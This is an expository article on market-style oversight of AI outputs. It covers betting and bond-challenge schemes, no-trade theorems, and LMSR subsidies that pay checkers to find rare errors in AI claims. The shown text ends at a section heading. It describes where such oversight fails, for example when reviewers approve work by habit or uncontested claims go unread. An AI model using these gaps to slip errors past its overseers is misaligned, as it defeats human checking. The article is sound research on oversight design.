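# Paying for disagreement in market-style oversight of AI outputs

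## Betting on AI claims and challenging them

Market-style oversight checks the work of AI systems by letting other agents, human or AI, bet money on whether that work is right. It is part of scalable oversight, which *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes as the problem of supplying useful human feedback to AI models that may be more capable than the humans judging them. Someone who cannot judge every output can still offer money to whoever finds a mistake, and rely on the prospect of profit to attract people who know where to look.

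Mistakes may be rare, which makes them expensive to find. A claim is a statement about an AI output that is either correct or wrong, such as "this code meets its specification". The claimant is the agent that makes the claim or stands behind it, usually the AI system itself. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 claims and 100 are wrong, an error rate (ε) of 1%. The operator of the scheme wants outsiders to find those 100. A checker is an outsider who can pay to learn whether a claim is correct, and the checking cost (c) is $1 per claim. Since nobody knows in advance which claims are wrong, finding all the errors means checking every claim, which costs $10,000, or $100 per error.

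The economist Robin Hanson, in *News Error Markets*, puts the average error rate of individual claims in news text at about 1–2%. AI models have had higher error rates. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gave the share of incorrect claims as 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, a 2025 model, and 12.7% for the earlier o3. The drop is good for users, but it leaves a checker with about a third as many errors to find for the same amount of reading.

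### Two ways to stake money on a claim

In a betting scheme, the operator opens a market on each claim. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the claim is correct and nothing if it is wrong. The resolver is the person, model or procedure that decides whether the claim is correct. Traders have a reason to buy if they think the claim is more likely to be correct than the price implies, and to sell if they think it is less likely. Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that this is why practitioners often read the price as a probability. Before anyone has examined the code, a contract on one of the 10,000 claims should trade at about 99 cents. A checker who then finds a bug can sell a contract, receiving 99 cents now and owing $1 later only if the resolver rules the claim correct. If the checker sells enough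 contracts, the price drops, which warns the operator before they rely on the code.

Hanson's proposal applies this to journalism. Someone, perhaps the publisher, pays to open a market on whether a particular kind of judge would find a published claim erroneous. Readers see the result as coloured text, with pink for a chance of error above 5%, red for one above 25%, and green for claims priced as safe. Authors could signal confidence by making standing offers to bet on their own accuracy, which *News Error Markets* calls "truth bonds". The price estimates the chance that the judge would find an error if the claim were judged. If the judge is unreliable, even a price that forecasts the ruling well will be an unreliable guide to the claim's accuracy.

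In a challenge scheme, a claim stands unless somebody disputes it within a time limit, and there is no market price. One example is UMA, a protocol that settles questions for prediction markets, among other uses. A request states the question, the reward for answering it, the size of the deposit and the length of the challenge period. A proposer (the claimant) posts an answer with the deposit, called a bond, which the proposer loses if the ruling goes against the answer. If nobody objects in time, the answer becomes final and the proposer gets the bond back with the reward. Anyone who objects must also post a bond. Holders of UMA's token who have staked their holdings then act as the resolver by voting on the dispute. A disputer who wins recovers the dispute bond and receives a portion of the proposer's bond as a bounty, which is a payment for a successful challenge.

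On Polymarket, a large prediction market that relies on this procedure, the challenge period lasts two hours and each side's bond is usually $750. A successful disputer gets the $750 back plus half of the proposer's bond, $375, while an unsuccessful one loses the $750.

Several recent designs apply this pattern to AI agents, but they differ over who may object. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an agent posts a stake before it starts a task, and the task counts as successful unless the client challenges the result within a set period by posting a matching bond. Panels of human experts or AI agents decide the cases that an algorithm cannot. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) also has the user bring the challenge and post a bond. If an independent verifier finds that the agent broke a promise, the user receives a sum set aside for the purpose. Otherwise,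 the provider keeps the bond. Shi and Joo's *Operator* (2025) lets anyone bring a challenge or contest the ruling on one, so a dispute ends only when a verdict goes unchallenged for a set period. This difference matters for catching rare errors, because a user who hired an agent to avoid doing the work is unlikely to redo it as a check, and the first two designs don't let anyone else bring a challenge.

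A bettor can profit from confirming that a claim is correct, as long as the price is below $1, but a challenger earns nothing from a correct claim, however carefully they examine it.

### What one look is worth

Suppose that someone stands ready to buy or sell one contract on every claim at 99 cents, and that the resolver never errs. A perfect checker pays $1 to examine a claim and learns the truth. If the claim is correct, the checker buys at 99 cents, collects $1 and gains 1 cent. If the claim is wrong, the checker sells at 99 cents, owes nothing and gains 99 cents. The average gain is

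0.99 × 1¢ + 0.01 × 99¢ = 1.98¢

against a cost of 100 cents. Over the whole batch the checker takes in $198 and spends $10,000.

When the price is at its fair level of 1 − ε, the average gain per contract is 2ε(1 − ε). Half of that comes from the many correct claims and half from the few wrong ones. For small error rates, the gain is nearly proportional to ε, so if an AI system errs a tenth as often, checking a claim is worth about a tenth as much.

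| Error rate | Fair price | Average gain per contract | Contracts needed to cover $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95¢ | 9.5¢ | 11 |
| 1% | 99¢ | 1.98¢ | 51 |
| 0.1% | 99.9¢ | 0.2¢ | 501 |

One remedy, based on the last column, is to let the checker trade more. With 51 contracts on each claim at 99 cents, the checker earns about $1.01 and comes out a cent ahead. But whoever takes the other side loses an average of $1.01 per claim to someone who has examined it. The remedy therefore needs someone willing to take that side at stakes large enough to cover the cost of checking. Ordinary traders are unlikely to do so, and the no-trade theorem in economics gives conditions under which rational agents refuse such bets altogether. Checkers cannot fund one another by trading among themselves, because a bet between two of them only moves money from one to the other, and the pair is $2 poorer after each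 has paid $1 to examine the claim.

Somebody outside the group therefore has to put money in. If the operator does, and checkers as a group can earn more than they lose, the money is a subsidy. In a challenge scheme, the claimant's forfeited bond can also fund the bounty, but this income shrinks as claimants make fewer mistakes. Shi and Joo allow for this by suggesting "subsidized challengers" for cases where agents consider an error too unlikely to be worth pursuing. The operator pays these challengers to investigate regardless of the expected profit.

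### Where the designs come from

Betting schemes descend from prediction markets and from Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices combine knowledge scattered across many people. Prediction markets have a respectable record. Kota cites a finding that across five US presidential elections, they came closer to the outcome than polls did 74% of the time. But elections are a favourable case, because millions of people already follow them and disagree about who will win, so traders don't need to be paid to form an opinion. Nobody is likely to have an opinion about one AI claim among thousands until somebody spends money on evaluating it. Software agents can also do the trading. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes artificial prediction markets, which simulate trading among such agents to produce a probability estimate.

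Market-style oversight also grew out of AI debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. A model has a reason to tell the truth if its opponent can catch a lie and refute it convincingly. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) turned this into a market in which one model predicts what a human will conclude and another is rewarded for shifting that conclusion. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) built a version with language models, and *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extended the idea beyond yes-or-no forecasts.

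Challenge schemes come from outsourced computation, where someone with a weak computer pays strangers to run a heavy calculation. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol in which the solver and any challenger both put down deposits, and the rules narrow their dispute to a very small calculation. If the task is to multiply two large matrices, the challenger names one entry as wrong and writes out the running sum that should have produced it. The solver must then point to a faulty step in that sum. The network only has to check a single multiplication and addition, and the cheat's deposit compensates the others.

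Disputes of this kind now protect real money. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes their use in systems that process transactions away from the main blockchain and post only the results. In Arbitrum's *BoLD*, one such system, an honest claim becomes final after 6.4 days, and anyone may challenge it until then. *TAO* (2025) adapts the approach to neural networks and allows for the small numerical differences that arise when different hardware runs the same model.

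Two features of this earlier work do not carry over easily. A computation has one right answer that anyone can reproduce, whereas competent people can disagree about whether code meets a loosely written specification. The guarantee in Jain and colleagues also assumes that, for every solution, either some participant is able and willing to check all of it or a fixed share of participants will each check a part. They were responding to what they call the verifier's dilemma, in which it may not be worthwhile to check work that others have probably got right. The operator cannot take a willing checker for granted when the error rate is 1% and each check costs $1.

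### Staying in the scheme and looking before acting

An operator who notices that checkers are leaving will be tempted to pay participants for each trade, which makes it more profitable to trade without checking. Suppose the operator of the 99-cent market offers $1 for every claim on which a participant trades. A participant who checks the claim first spends that dollar on checking and keeps only the 1.98 cents from the bet, while one who buys at 99 cents without checking breaks even on the bet, on average, and keeps the whole dollar. The market will be busy, but its prices will contain no information because participants will trade without checking.

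The example separates two aims, engagement and being informed, and a scheme can meet either without the other. Engagement means that participants stay because taking part pays at least as well as leaving. Being informed means that they look before they act. Let G be what a participant earns per claim after looking, before subtracting the cost c of looking, and let U be what the same participant earns per claim without looking. Engagement requires the larger of G − c and U to be at least zero, or at least what the participant could earn elsewhere. Being informed requires G − U to be at least c. An operator can secure engagement by funding a large enough flat fee, but the fee raises G and U by the same amount, so G − U stays at 1.98 cents.

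Participants who stay involved without checking anything are a familiar problem in human oversight. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that people who receive too many requests to verify an agent's work may start approving it by habit. Fixed pay does nothing to prevent this. *TAO*, for instance, pays the committee members who arbitrate its disputes the same amount whichever side wins, which removes a motive to favour one party but by itself gives them no reason to read the evidence closely. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who decide how hard to scrutinise AI output. When the model adds a reward that rises with the amount of scrutiny, more types of worker verify the output before passing it on, and quality suffers in a narrower range of cases. This remedy requires an employer who can observe scrutiny, whereas a market operator sees trades and challenges and has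 to infer scrutiny from them.

Bonds do the opposite, keeping out uninformed disputers without attracting new ones. If 1% of claims were wrong, someone who disputed them blindly on Polymarket's terms would win $375 once in a hundred attempts and lose $750 the other 99 times, an average loss of about $739 per dispute. Anyone who disputes for profit has therefore checked the claim first or has good evidence from elsewhere. If few people find checking worthwhile, there will be few disputes.

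A healthy scheme would also produce few disputes. UMA reports that 99.8% of requests settle without a vote, while Kota puts the share of disputed proposals at about 1.5%. The figures differ, but both show nearly everything passing unopposed, and an operator cannot tell from either whether people examined the answers and found them sound or nobody examined them. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026), which proposes challengeable claims for damage done by AI agents, acknowledges that an uncontested settlement is only as good as the assumption that a rational challenger exists.

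Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because an operator who accepts all 10,000 claims unread is right about 99% of them but finds none of the 100 errors. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the AI answers. In their trial on a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would have scored very well.

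## Why informed agents decline to bet against each other

Checkers who trade only among themselves cannot recover the cost of checking. Economic theory also predicts that, under certain conditions, they would not bet with one another at all, even when they have different evidence and disagree about the claim.

### A bet at 99 cents

Suppose Alice, a checker, offers to sell Bob a contract on one of the 10,000 claims at the usual 99 cents. Selling the contract is a bet that the claim is wrong. Bob has not examined the claim, and 99 cents looks fair to him at first.

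But Bob should ask why Alice wants to sell. If she had read the code and found it sound, the contract would be worth $1 to her and she would want to buy. If she had not read it, she would expect to break even and would have no reason to trade. So she must have found a bug, which makes the contract worthless. Bob declines, and he would decline at 50 cents or 10 cents for the same reason. Alice has spent $1, found a real error and earned nothing.

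Alice and Bob also end up not betting when both have examined the claim and neither is sure. Suppose each examination catches 90% of errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct claims, and that Alice and Bob make their mistakes independently. (Copies of one AI model would tend to make the same mistakes, so they would disagree less often.) Alice's examination raises an alarm and Bob's does not. On her own evidence, Alice puts the chance of an error at about 48% and values the contract at 52 cents. Bob puts the chance at about 0.1% and values the contract at 99.9 cents. Any price in between seems acceptable to both.

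However, each can infer the other's result from the other's willingness to trade. Someone who had seen both results would put the chance of an error at about 8.4% and value the contract at 91.6 cents. If Alice asks for 99 cents, Bob realises that she must have had an alarm, lowers his valuation to 91.6 cents and refuses. If the price is 80 cents, Bob wants to buy, but Alice realises that his examination must have come back clean, and she refuses. At 91.6 cents, neither expects to gain from trading.

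### Common knowledge and Aumann's theorem

Alice and Bob each have to think about what the other knows and what the other thinks they know. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. For example, an event is common knowledge between two people if they watch it together, in sight of each other.

A prior is the probability that someone assigns to an event before seeing any private evidence, and a posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. People with a common prior start from the same probabilities, so any later disagreement must come from having seen different evidence. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

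The proof uses averaging. We can think of Alice's evidence as sorting all possible situations into groups. She knows which group contains the true situation, but she cannot tell the situations within that group apart. Bob's evidence sorts the same situations into different groups. The proof considers the smallest collection of situations that contains the true one and splits none of Alice's or Bob's groups. Whatever is common knowledge between them holds in every situation in this collection.

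1. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice puts the chance of an error at 48%. Then the chance is 48% in every one of her groups in the collection.
2. Her groups fill the collection exactly, so the chance over the whole collection is also 48%.
3. Bob's groups fill the same collection. If it is common knowledge that he puts the chance at 0.1%, the chance over the whole collection must be 0.1%.
4. With a common prior, the collection has only one chance of error, so the two figures cannot differ.

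Knowing each other's opinions is not enough to make two people agree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely situations in which one person assigns a probability of 1/2 to an event, the other assigns 1/3 to the same event, and each knows the other's figure. They can still disagree because the person who assigns 1/3 cannot rule out a situation in which the other would be unsure of that figure.

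Exchanging estimates removes this kind of gap. In another of Aumann's examples, two people who know nothing about a coin's bias each toss it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they share these estimates, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, one exchange may not be enough, but they will keep revising and announcing their estimates until they agree.

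### The no-trade theorem

Aumann's theorem concerns opinions. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a similar result about trade, under four assumptions:

- No trader enjoys risk for its own sake.
- Before any private evidence arrives, the traders have already made every exchange that would benefit some of them without harming others. This includes any insurance they wanted.
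- The traders agree on how to read evidence. They may disagree about how likely the claim is to be correct, but they agree on how likely an alarm would be if it were correct and if it were wrong.
- When a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone involved finds it acceptable.

Under these conditions, private evidence cannot give anyone a reason to trade. Every trader is indifferent between the proposed trade and no trade, and if all of them strictly dislike risk, they do not trade. This result holds under any market rules, so an operator cannot avoid it by changing how traders submit their offers.

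For the proof, suppose that after evidence arrives, it is common knowledge that everyone finds some trade acceptable, and that Alice strictly gains from it. Before the evidence arrived, the traders could have signed a contract to carry out this trade if its acceptability became common knowledge, and otherwise to do nothing. Alice would have expected to gain from this contract, and nobody would have expected to lose, because common knowledge ensures that every trader finds the trade acceptable in every case the condition covers. Because the traders agree about the evidence, they could have replaced this contract with an ordinary one that depends only on whether the claim is correct. But by assumption they had already used up all such opportunities, so the trade cannot exist.

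The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx Theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

The theorem requires difficult reasoning from traders, as an example from Milgrom and Stokey shows. Alice and Bob consider a $1 bet at even odds. Their chances of winning depend on which one of five clues is true, and each has only partial information about that.

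| True clue | Chance of this clue | Chance that Alice wins | What Alice knows | What Bob knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the true clue is 3. Alice knows that it is 3 or 4, and Bob knows that it is 2 or 3, which gives each of them a two-thirds chance of winning. If they consider only their own evidence, both accept. Both still accept if they think one step further. Alice can see that Bob would accept on his own evidence whether the clue was 3 or 4, so she concludes that she can learn nothing from his acceptance.

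Alice and Bob find a reason to decline the bet only if they reason inward from the ends of the table. If the clue were 1, Bob would know it and refuse. So if Alice knew that the clue was 1 or 2, she would refuse too, because Bob would accept only at 2, where she usually loses. Similarly, if the clue were 5, Alice would know it and refuse, so Bob would refuse whenever he knew it was 4 or 5. The bet can go ahead only at clue 3, where each is equally likely to win. If Alice and Bob dislike risk even slightly, they both decline.

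### Adding up the money

Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating speculation as a zero-sum game. In the model, traders share a prior, their gains and losses cancel out, and nobody uses the market as insurance. Anyone can stay out, so a trader who takes part must have an expected gain of at least zero, given the price and their own evidence. The average of that expected gain over all the evidence the trader might have had at that price is then also at least zero. Since all traders' gains add up to zero, these averages do too, so each must be exactly zero. Risk-averse traders therefore stay out, while risk-neutral ones may trade but expect no profit.

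Tirole illustrates the point with a seminar speaker who might offer to bet that a proposition is true. Listeners with no particular knowledge of the topic would decline, because the speaker has studied it, but a listener with a counterexample would accept. The speaker realises that only people with counterexamples would accept, and so doesn't offer the bet. A company that makes standing offers to bet on its AI system's claims, like the "truth bonds" in Hanson's proposal, is in the speaker's position. It needs some other benefit from the offers, such as customers' trust, to make up for the money it will lose to people who find errors.

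### Paying to learn

These theorems take traders' evidence as given and do not explain why anyone would pay to obtain it. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) addresses that problem. In its model, the return on an asset has one part that traders can pay to learn and another that nobody can learn. Traders who do not pay can still watch the price and try to infer what the informed traders know. Random changes in the asset's supply, a kind of disturbance economists call noise, make that inference harder.

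Without noise, if some traders pay for information, the price reveals everything they have learned. Everyone else then gets the information free, so each paying trader would do better to stop paying. If nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and a trader can profit by being the first to buy information if the cost is low enough. Neither situation is stable, so the market has no competitive equilibrium.

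The condition about cost matters for oversight. Suppose traders have risk aversion a, information costs c, and n is the variance of the part of the payoff they can learn divided by the variance of the part they cannot. A market without noise fails to have an equilibrium only when e^(ac) is less than √(1 + n). At higher costs, it has an equilibrium in which nobody buys information. Nobody pays to check claims in the 99-cent market either if traders can bet only one contract on each claim, because even the first checker would lose money.

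Noise lets informed traders keep some of the value of what they learn, so more people pay for information. In Grossman and Stiglitz's worked model, this added information exactly offsets the added noise, leaving the price as informative as before. Making information cheaper does make the price more informative. These results depend on particular assumptions about traders' attitudes to risk and on the assumption that they can trade without moving the price, which is unlikely in a small market on a single claim. Still, the model suggests that an operator might get more for their money by making claims easier to check than by attracting careless bettors.

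### Disagreement, amusement and insurance

Tirole lists four departures from the assumptions that can restore trade: some traders enjoy risk, hold different priors, trade irrationally or regardless of price, or want to hedge. An operator is unlikely to want AI agents that enjoy risk, but the other three are more plausible.

If Alice's prior is that 2% of claims are wrong and Bob's is 0.5%, she values the contract at 98 cents and he values it at 99.5 cents. They can trade at 98.75 cents, and each expects to gain 0.75 cents. Copies of one model with the same instructions would presumably start with similar priors, while models from different developers might not. But Alice and Bob can make this bet without reading any code, so the bet alone doesn't pay for checking. Their disagreement is also unlikely to last, since a batch of 10,000 settled claims would show them that the error rate was close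 to 1%.

Even traders with different priors may stop betting if one of them can verify the claim. In *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, Galanis (2025) asks when such traders can still trade while their differing valuations are common knowledge. In one example, a security pays either 1 or −1, and each of two traders privately learns half of what is needed to work out which. Whatever they learn, one expects −1/3 and the other expects 1/3, so they remain willing to bet. Galanis proves that they cannot trade in this way if one participant would recognise the security's highest or lowest possible value whenever it arose. For a claim about code, a checker who would be certain on finding a bug is enough to prevent trade, even if finding nothing would leave some doubt. The result covers a single round. Over several rounds, traders' announcements can rule out the case that the checker would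 have recognised, and betting can then resume.

Noise traders bet for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as amusement or a mistaken tip, and their losses can reward people who do research. The blogger aashishreddy points out in *How Prediction Markets Handle Liquidity, Noise, and Manipulation* that presidential elections attract such bettors, but few people would bet for fun on how a higher minimum wage affects unemployment. Thousands of claims about code would probably attract even fewer. To pay for checking the whole batch, noise traders would have to lose $10,000 on it. The operator could build AI agents that bet at random, but would have to keep refilling their accounts, which is an indirect subsidy.

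Hedging is a more realistic source of money. A hedger accepts an average loss in return for protection against a larger one. AI agents have nothing to protect unless somebody gives them a stake, but the people who rely on their work have something to protect. A company about to install the code might sell contracts that pay $1 if the code is correct, at 98 cents each, a cent below their fair value. It loses 2 cents on each contract if the code is correct and gains 98 cents if the code is wrong, which helps pay for the damage.

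Whether this money pays for checking depends on how much protection the company wants. Someone who buys these contracts without looking earns an average of

0.99 × 2¢ − 0.01 × 98¢ = 1¢

on each. Someone who checks first, and buys only when the code is correct, earns an average of 1.98 cents per contract before the cost of checking. Looking therefore adds 0.98 cents per contract, and it takes 103 contracts to repay the $1. That many contracts would protect the company against a loss of about $101. If it has less at stake, the buyer does better to act as an ordinary insurer and never read the code. If it has more at stake, the buyer has a reason to check but will then refuse to trade when there is a bug, leaving the company without protection in exactly the case it was worried about. The refusal is at least a useful warning.

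### People who bet anyway

The last departure is limited reasoning, which laboratory experiments show is common among people. *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade* (Magnani and Oprea, 2026) reports a study in which two participants each received an object of unknown value and a noisy private signal about it. Each object would be worth the same to either participant. They decided simultaneously whether to swap, and choosing to swap carried a small cost. Rational participants would never swap, because a partner's willingness to give up an object is a sign that it is worth little, but 66% chose to.

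In another version, participants made a separate decision for each combination of signals that they and their partner might have, so they no longer had to infer anything from the partner's willingness to trade. The share who chose to trade fell to 10–20%. Magnani and Oprea estimate that 33–54% of participants had been skipping this inference. About a third processed information imprecisely, and 14–32% focused too much on their own signal. Overconfidence did not explain the trading, and the participants who scored highest on cognitive tests traded more than the others. Greater capability therefore may not lead an AI agent to avoid such bets.

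Other experiments find less trade, though still more than the theory allows. In *No trade* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2011), buyers and sellers bargained over an asset whose value depended on both sides' private signals. They traded between 19% and 35% of the time, depending on the trading rules and on how the signals determined the value. According to the 2007 working paper of the same name, buyers usually gained at the sellers' expense. *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting* (Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues, 2015) reports high rates of betting even in negative-sum games, where the players are certain to lose money as a group.

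Experience reduces the mistake. In *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2008) ran a market for 30 rounds in which participants received clues about an asset's value and then set the prices at which they would buy and sell. In some sessions, both sides of a trade earned a fixed commission, so both could gain. In others, one side's gain was the other's loss. Trade began at similar levels in both, then held steady with the commission and fell substantially without it, partly because people who had lost money became more cautious about the prices they offered.

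Angrisani and colleagues also calculated what a hypothetical trader with private information could have earned in the markets without a commission. The profits were small and shrank over time, mainly because few participants were willing to trade. Checkers who relied on other people's mistakes would face the same problem and would also have to pay for their evidence, which participants in this experiment received free. AI agents that remember their losses or train on trading results might stop making such mistakes sooner than people do.

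### Whether limited computing power would make AI agents trade

In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) ask whether limits on computing power could restore trade among AI agents that share the same beliefs. Their model begins with an ordinary game in which two agents each have a finite set of moves. It has no asset, price or private evidence. Each agent commits in advance to an endless sequence of moves and receives the average payoff over the long run. The sequence must eventually repeat, and the length of the repeating block is the agent's "rationality level". A more powerful agent has a longer block, and in the main theorem each agent must use a block of exactly the length set by its level.

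Li and Deng let both agents' block lengths grow without limit while the relative difference between them shrinks to zero. The theorem concerns a relaxed form of Nash equilibrium, in which the most either agent could gain by changing strategy alone approaches zero as the blocks grow. The agents can reach such an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if, from some point onwards, their block lengths always differ.

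In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. When the blocks are equally long, a player who wins no more than half the rounds could switch to a sequence that beats the opponent's every time, gaining at least 1/2 per round on average. Li and Deng also consider agents that may choose blocks shorter than their maximum. In this game, at least one agent can then always gain 1/3 or more by switching, so the agents never reach equilibrium, whatever their maximum lengths.

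The link to markets is weak, because Li and Deng define "trade" as the failure to reach a Nash equilibrium. People in ordinary markets routinely trade in equilibrium, and two agents that keep revising their moves in Matching Pennies do not exchange an asset or learn whether a claim is correct. The failure also depends on the fixed, repeating sequences, since players who can toss real coins reach equilibrium by choosing each side half the time. The theorem therefore gives an operator little reason to expect that AI checkers with evidence about a claim will find anyone to bet against.

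### Money from outside

A sponsor can pay for the information directly, which is Hanson's reply, quoted by aashishreddy, to the complaint that dull markets fail for lack of noise traders. One way is to fund an automated market maker such as the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a program that always quotes a price and accepts bets on either side. The traders' gains no longer have to add up to zero, because the sponsor can cover a loss. The program also doesn't draw the conclusion Bob does from an offer to sell, so Alice can sell it her contract at the quoted price after she finds the bug.

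## Automated market makers as subsidised opponents

The LMSR gives the program a formula for its price and limits the sponsor's loss. Hanson introduced it in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) and worked out its costs in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). Both papers build on a much older way of paying forecasters.

### Paying one person for a probability

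Suppose the operator asks a single checker how likely a claim is to be correct and wants to pay for accuracy. If the checker reports a probability r, an obvious rule is to pay r dollars if the claim is correct and 1 − r dollars if it is wrong, but this rewards exaggeration. A checker who believes the probability is 90% expects to earn 82 cents by reporting 90% and 90 cents by reporting 100%.

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that gives people the highest expected payment when they report what they believe. The logarithmic rule pays b ln r, where r is now the probability that the checker gave to whichever outcome occurs, and b sets the size of the stakes. A checker who believes that the claim is correct with probability p, and reports r, expects

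p × b ln r + (1 − p) × b ln(1 − r).

The slope of this expression is b[p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)], which is zero only when r = p. If b is $1, a checker who believes 90% loses an average of 14 cents by reporting 99% instead of 90%, and 4 cents by reporting 80%. A checker who reports 100% and is wrong owes an unlimited amount. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so the operator adds a fixed sum to make taking part worthwhile.

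Scoring rules also reward people for finding things out, because better-informed honest reports earn more on average. They work less well when several people report, because ten checkers who find the same bug each collect the full reward, and if they disagree, the operator has to reconcile ten estimates.

### Sharing one score among many traders

Hanson's solution is to have everyone share one scoring rule. The program displays a current probability, and anyone may replace it with another. Whoever does so receives the score of the new probability and pays the score of the old one. Under the logarithmic rule, the trader's profit is

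b(ln new price − ln old price),

where both prices are for the outcome that occurs.

Take a claim with b at $10 and a starting chance of error of 1%. Alice finds something suspicious and moves the chance to 50%. Bob looks further and moves it to 99%. If the claim is wrong, Alice earns $10 × (ln 0.50 − ln 0.01) = $39.12, and Bob earns $10 × (ln 0.99 − ln 0.50) = $6.83. The 50% appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels when we add the two profits. The same happens with any number of traders, and the operator's total loss is

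b(ln final price − ln starting price).

Since a price cannot exceed 1, the operator's loss is never more than b ln(1/starting price), which is $46.05 here. If the market starts at 50%, the operator can lose at most b ln 2, or $6.93. If Carol had mistakenly moved the chance of error from 50% down to 10% before Bob arrived, she would have lost $16.09 to Bob, and the operator's loss would have been the same.

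Traders can use this system without seeing any logarithms. The program sells one contract that pays $1 if the claim is correct and another that pays $1 if it is wrong. (Buying the second for 1 cent is the same bet as selling the first for 99 cents.) Let q₁ and q₂ be the numbers of each that traders hold. The program keeps track of a cost function,

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

and charges each trader the amount by which their purchase raises C. The price of a very small purchase of contract i is

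pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

The two prices always add up to $1. A larger b makes them move more slowly, so a trader can buy more before the price becomes unattractive.

The two descriptions are equivalent, and *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2007) shows this for a wider family of designs. Taking logarithms of the price formula gives b ln pᵢ = qᵢ − C(q). When someone trades, qᵢ rises by what they will collect if outcome i occurs, and C rises by what they pay. The difference is their profit, so it equals the change in b ln pᵢ. To move the chance of error from 1% to 50%, Alice buys 45.95 contracts for $6.83. If the claim is wrong, the contracts pay $45.95, and her profit is the same $39.12 as before.

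### Why the no-trade result does not apply

Chen and Pennock point out that the operator's expected loss makes trading a positive-sum game for the traders, so the no-trade theorems no longer rule it out. The market can work with a single trader, and it doesn't need careless bettors to keep informed ones interested. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) uses this kind of market for its experiments on language models partly for these reasons.

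The subsidy gives traders a reason to trade only until the price reflects everything they know. After that, none of them expects to gain from trading with the market maker or with each other.

### What a check earns

Suppose a claim has error rate ε and the operator starts the price of the "correct" contract at 1 − ε. A perfect checker learns the truth and buys the winning contract until its price is almost $1. If the claim is correct, which happens with probability 1 − ε, the gain is b ln(1/(1 − ε)). If it is wrong, the gain is b ln(1/ε). The average is

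b × [ε ln(1/ε) + (1 − ε) ln(1/(1 − ε))] = b·H(ε).

H(ε) is the entropy of the claim, a standard measure of uncertainty. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is 0.693 nats for a claim equally likely to be correct or wrong, and 0.056 nats for one with a 1% chance of error. Hanson derives the same expression as the operator's expected cost for a market that starts at the operator's own beliefs and ends in certainty.

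Checking pays only if b·H(ε) is at least c, so the operator must set b to at least c/H(ε). The table gives the break-even values of b for a checking cost of $1. Every dollar amount scales with c.

| Error rate | b needed | Checker's gain if the claim is correct | Checker's gain if it is wrong (operator's worst-case loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.44 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 10% | $3.08 | $0.32 | $7.08 |
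| 1% | $17.86 | $0.18 | $82 |
| 0.1% | $126 | $0.13 | $874 |

The average payment for a check is $1 in every row. For the batch of 10,000 claims, the operator should expect to pay $10,000, of which about $1,780 goes to people who confirm correct claims and $8,220 to people who find errors. The total is still $100 per error, because the LMSR doesn't make errors cheaper to find.

As AI systems improve, the last column grows almost in proportion to 1/ε, so when errors become ten times rarer, the operator has to promise about ten times as much on each claim. If the batch turned out to contain 200 errors instead of 100, the operator would pay about $18,200. If every claim were wrong, perhaps because of one fault in the AI system, the operator would pay $822,000. An operator could limit this exposure by releasing the claims in smaller groups and adjusting the starting price after each group.

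Checkers take the other side of the same lopsided payments. Someone who checks 100 claims at a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of finding no errors and losing $82. Someone who checks 1,000 claims at a 0.1% error rate has the same chance of finding no errors, but would lose $873.

Most checks leave some doubt. The checker then earns, on average, b times the information gained, which is the entropy before the check minus the average entropy after it. The examination described earlier catches 90% of errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct claims. It raises an alarm on 1.9% of claims, after which the entropy is 0.692 nats. When there is no alarm, the entropy falls to 0.008 nats. The average afterwards is 0.021 nats, so the information gained is 0.035 nats, or 63% of what a perfect examination would provide. At the b in the table, the checker earns an average of 63 cents. To cover the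 $1, the operator must raise b to $28.54, which brings the worst-case loss to $131 per claim.

### Starting at the wrong price

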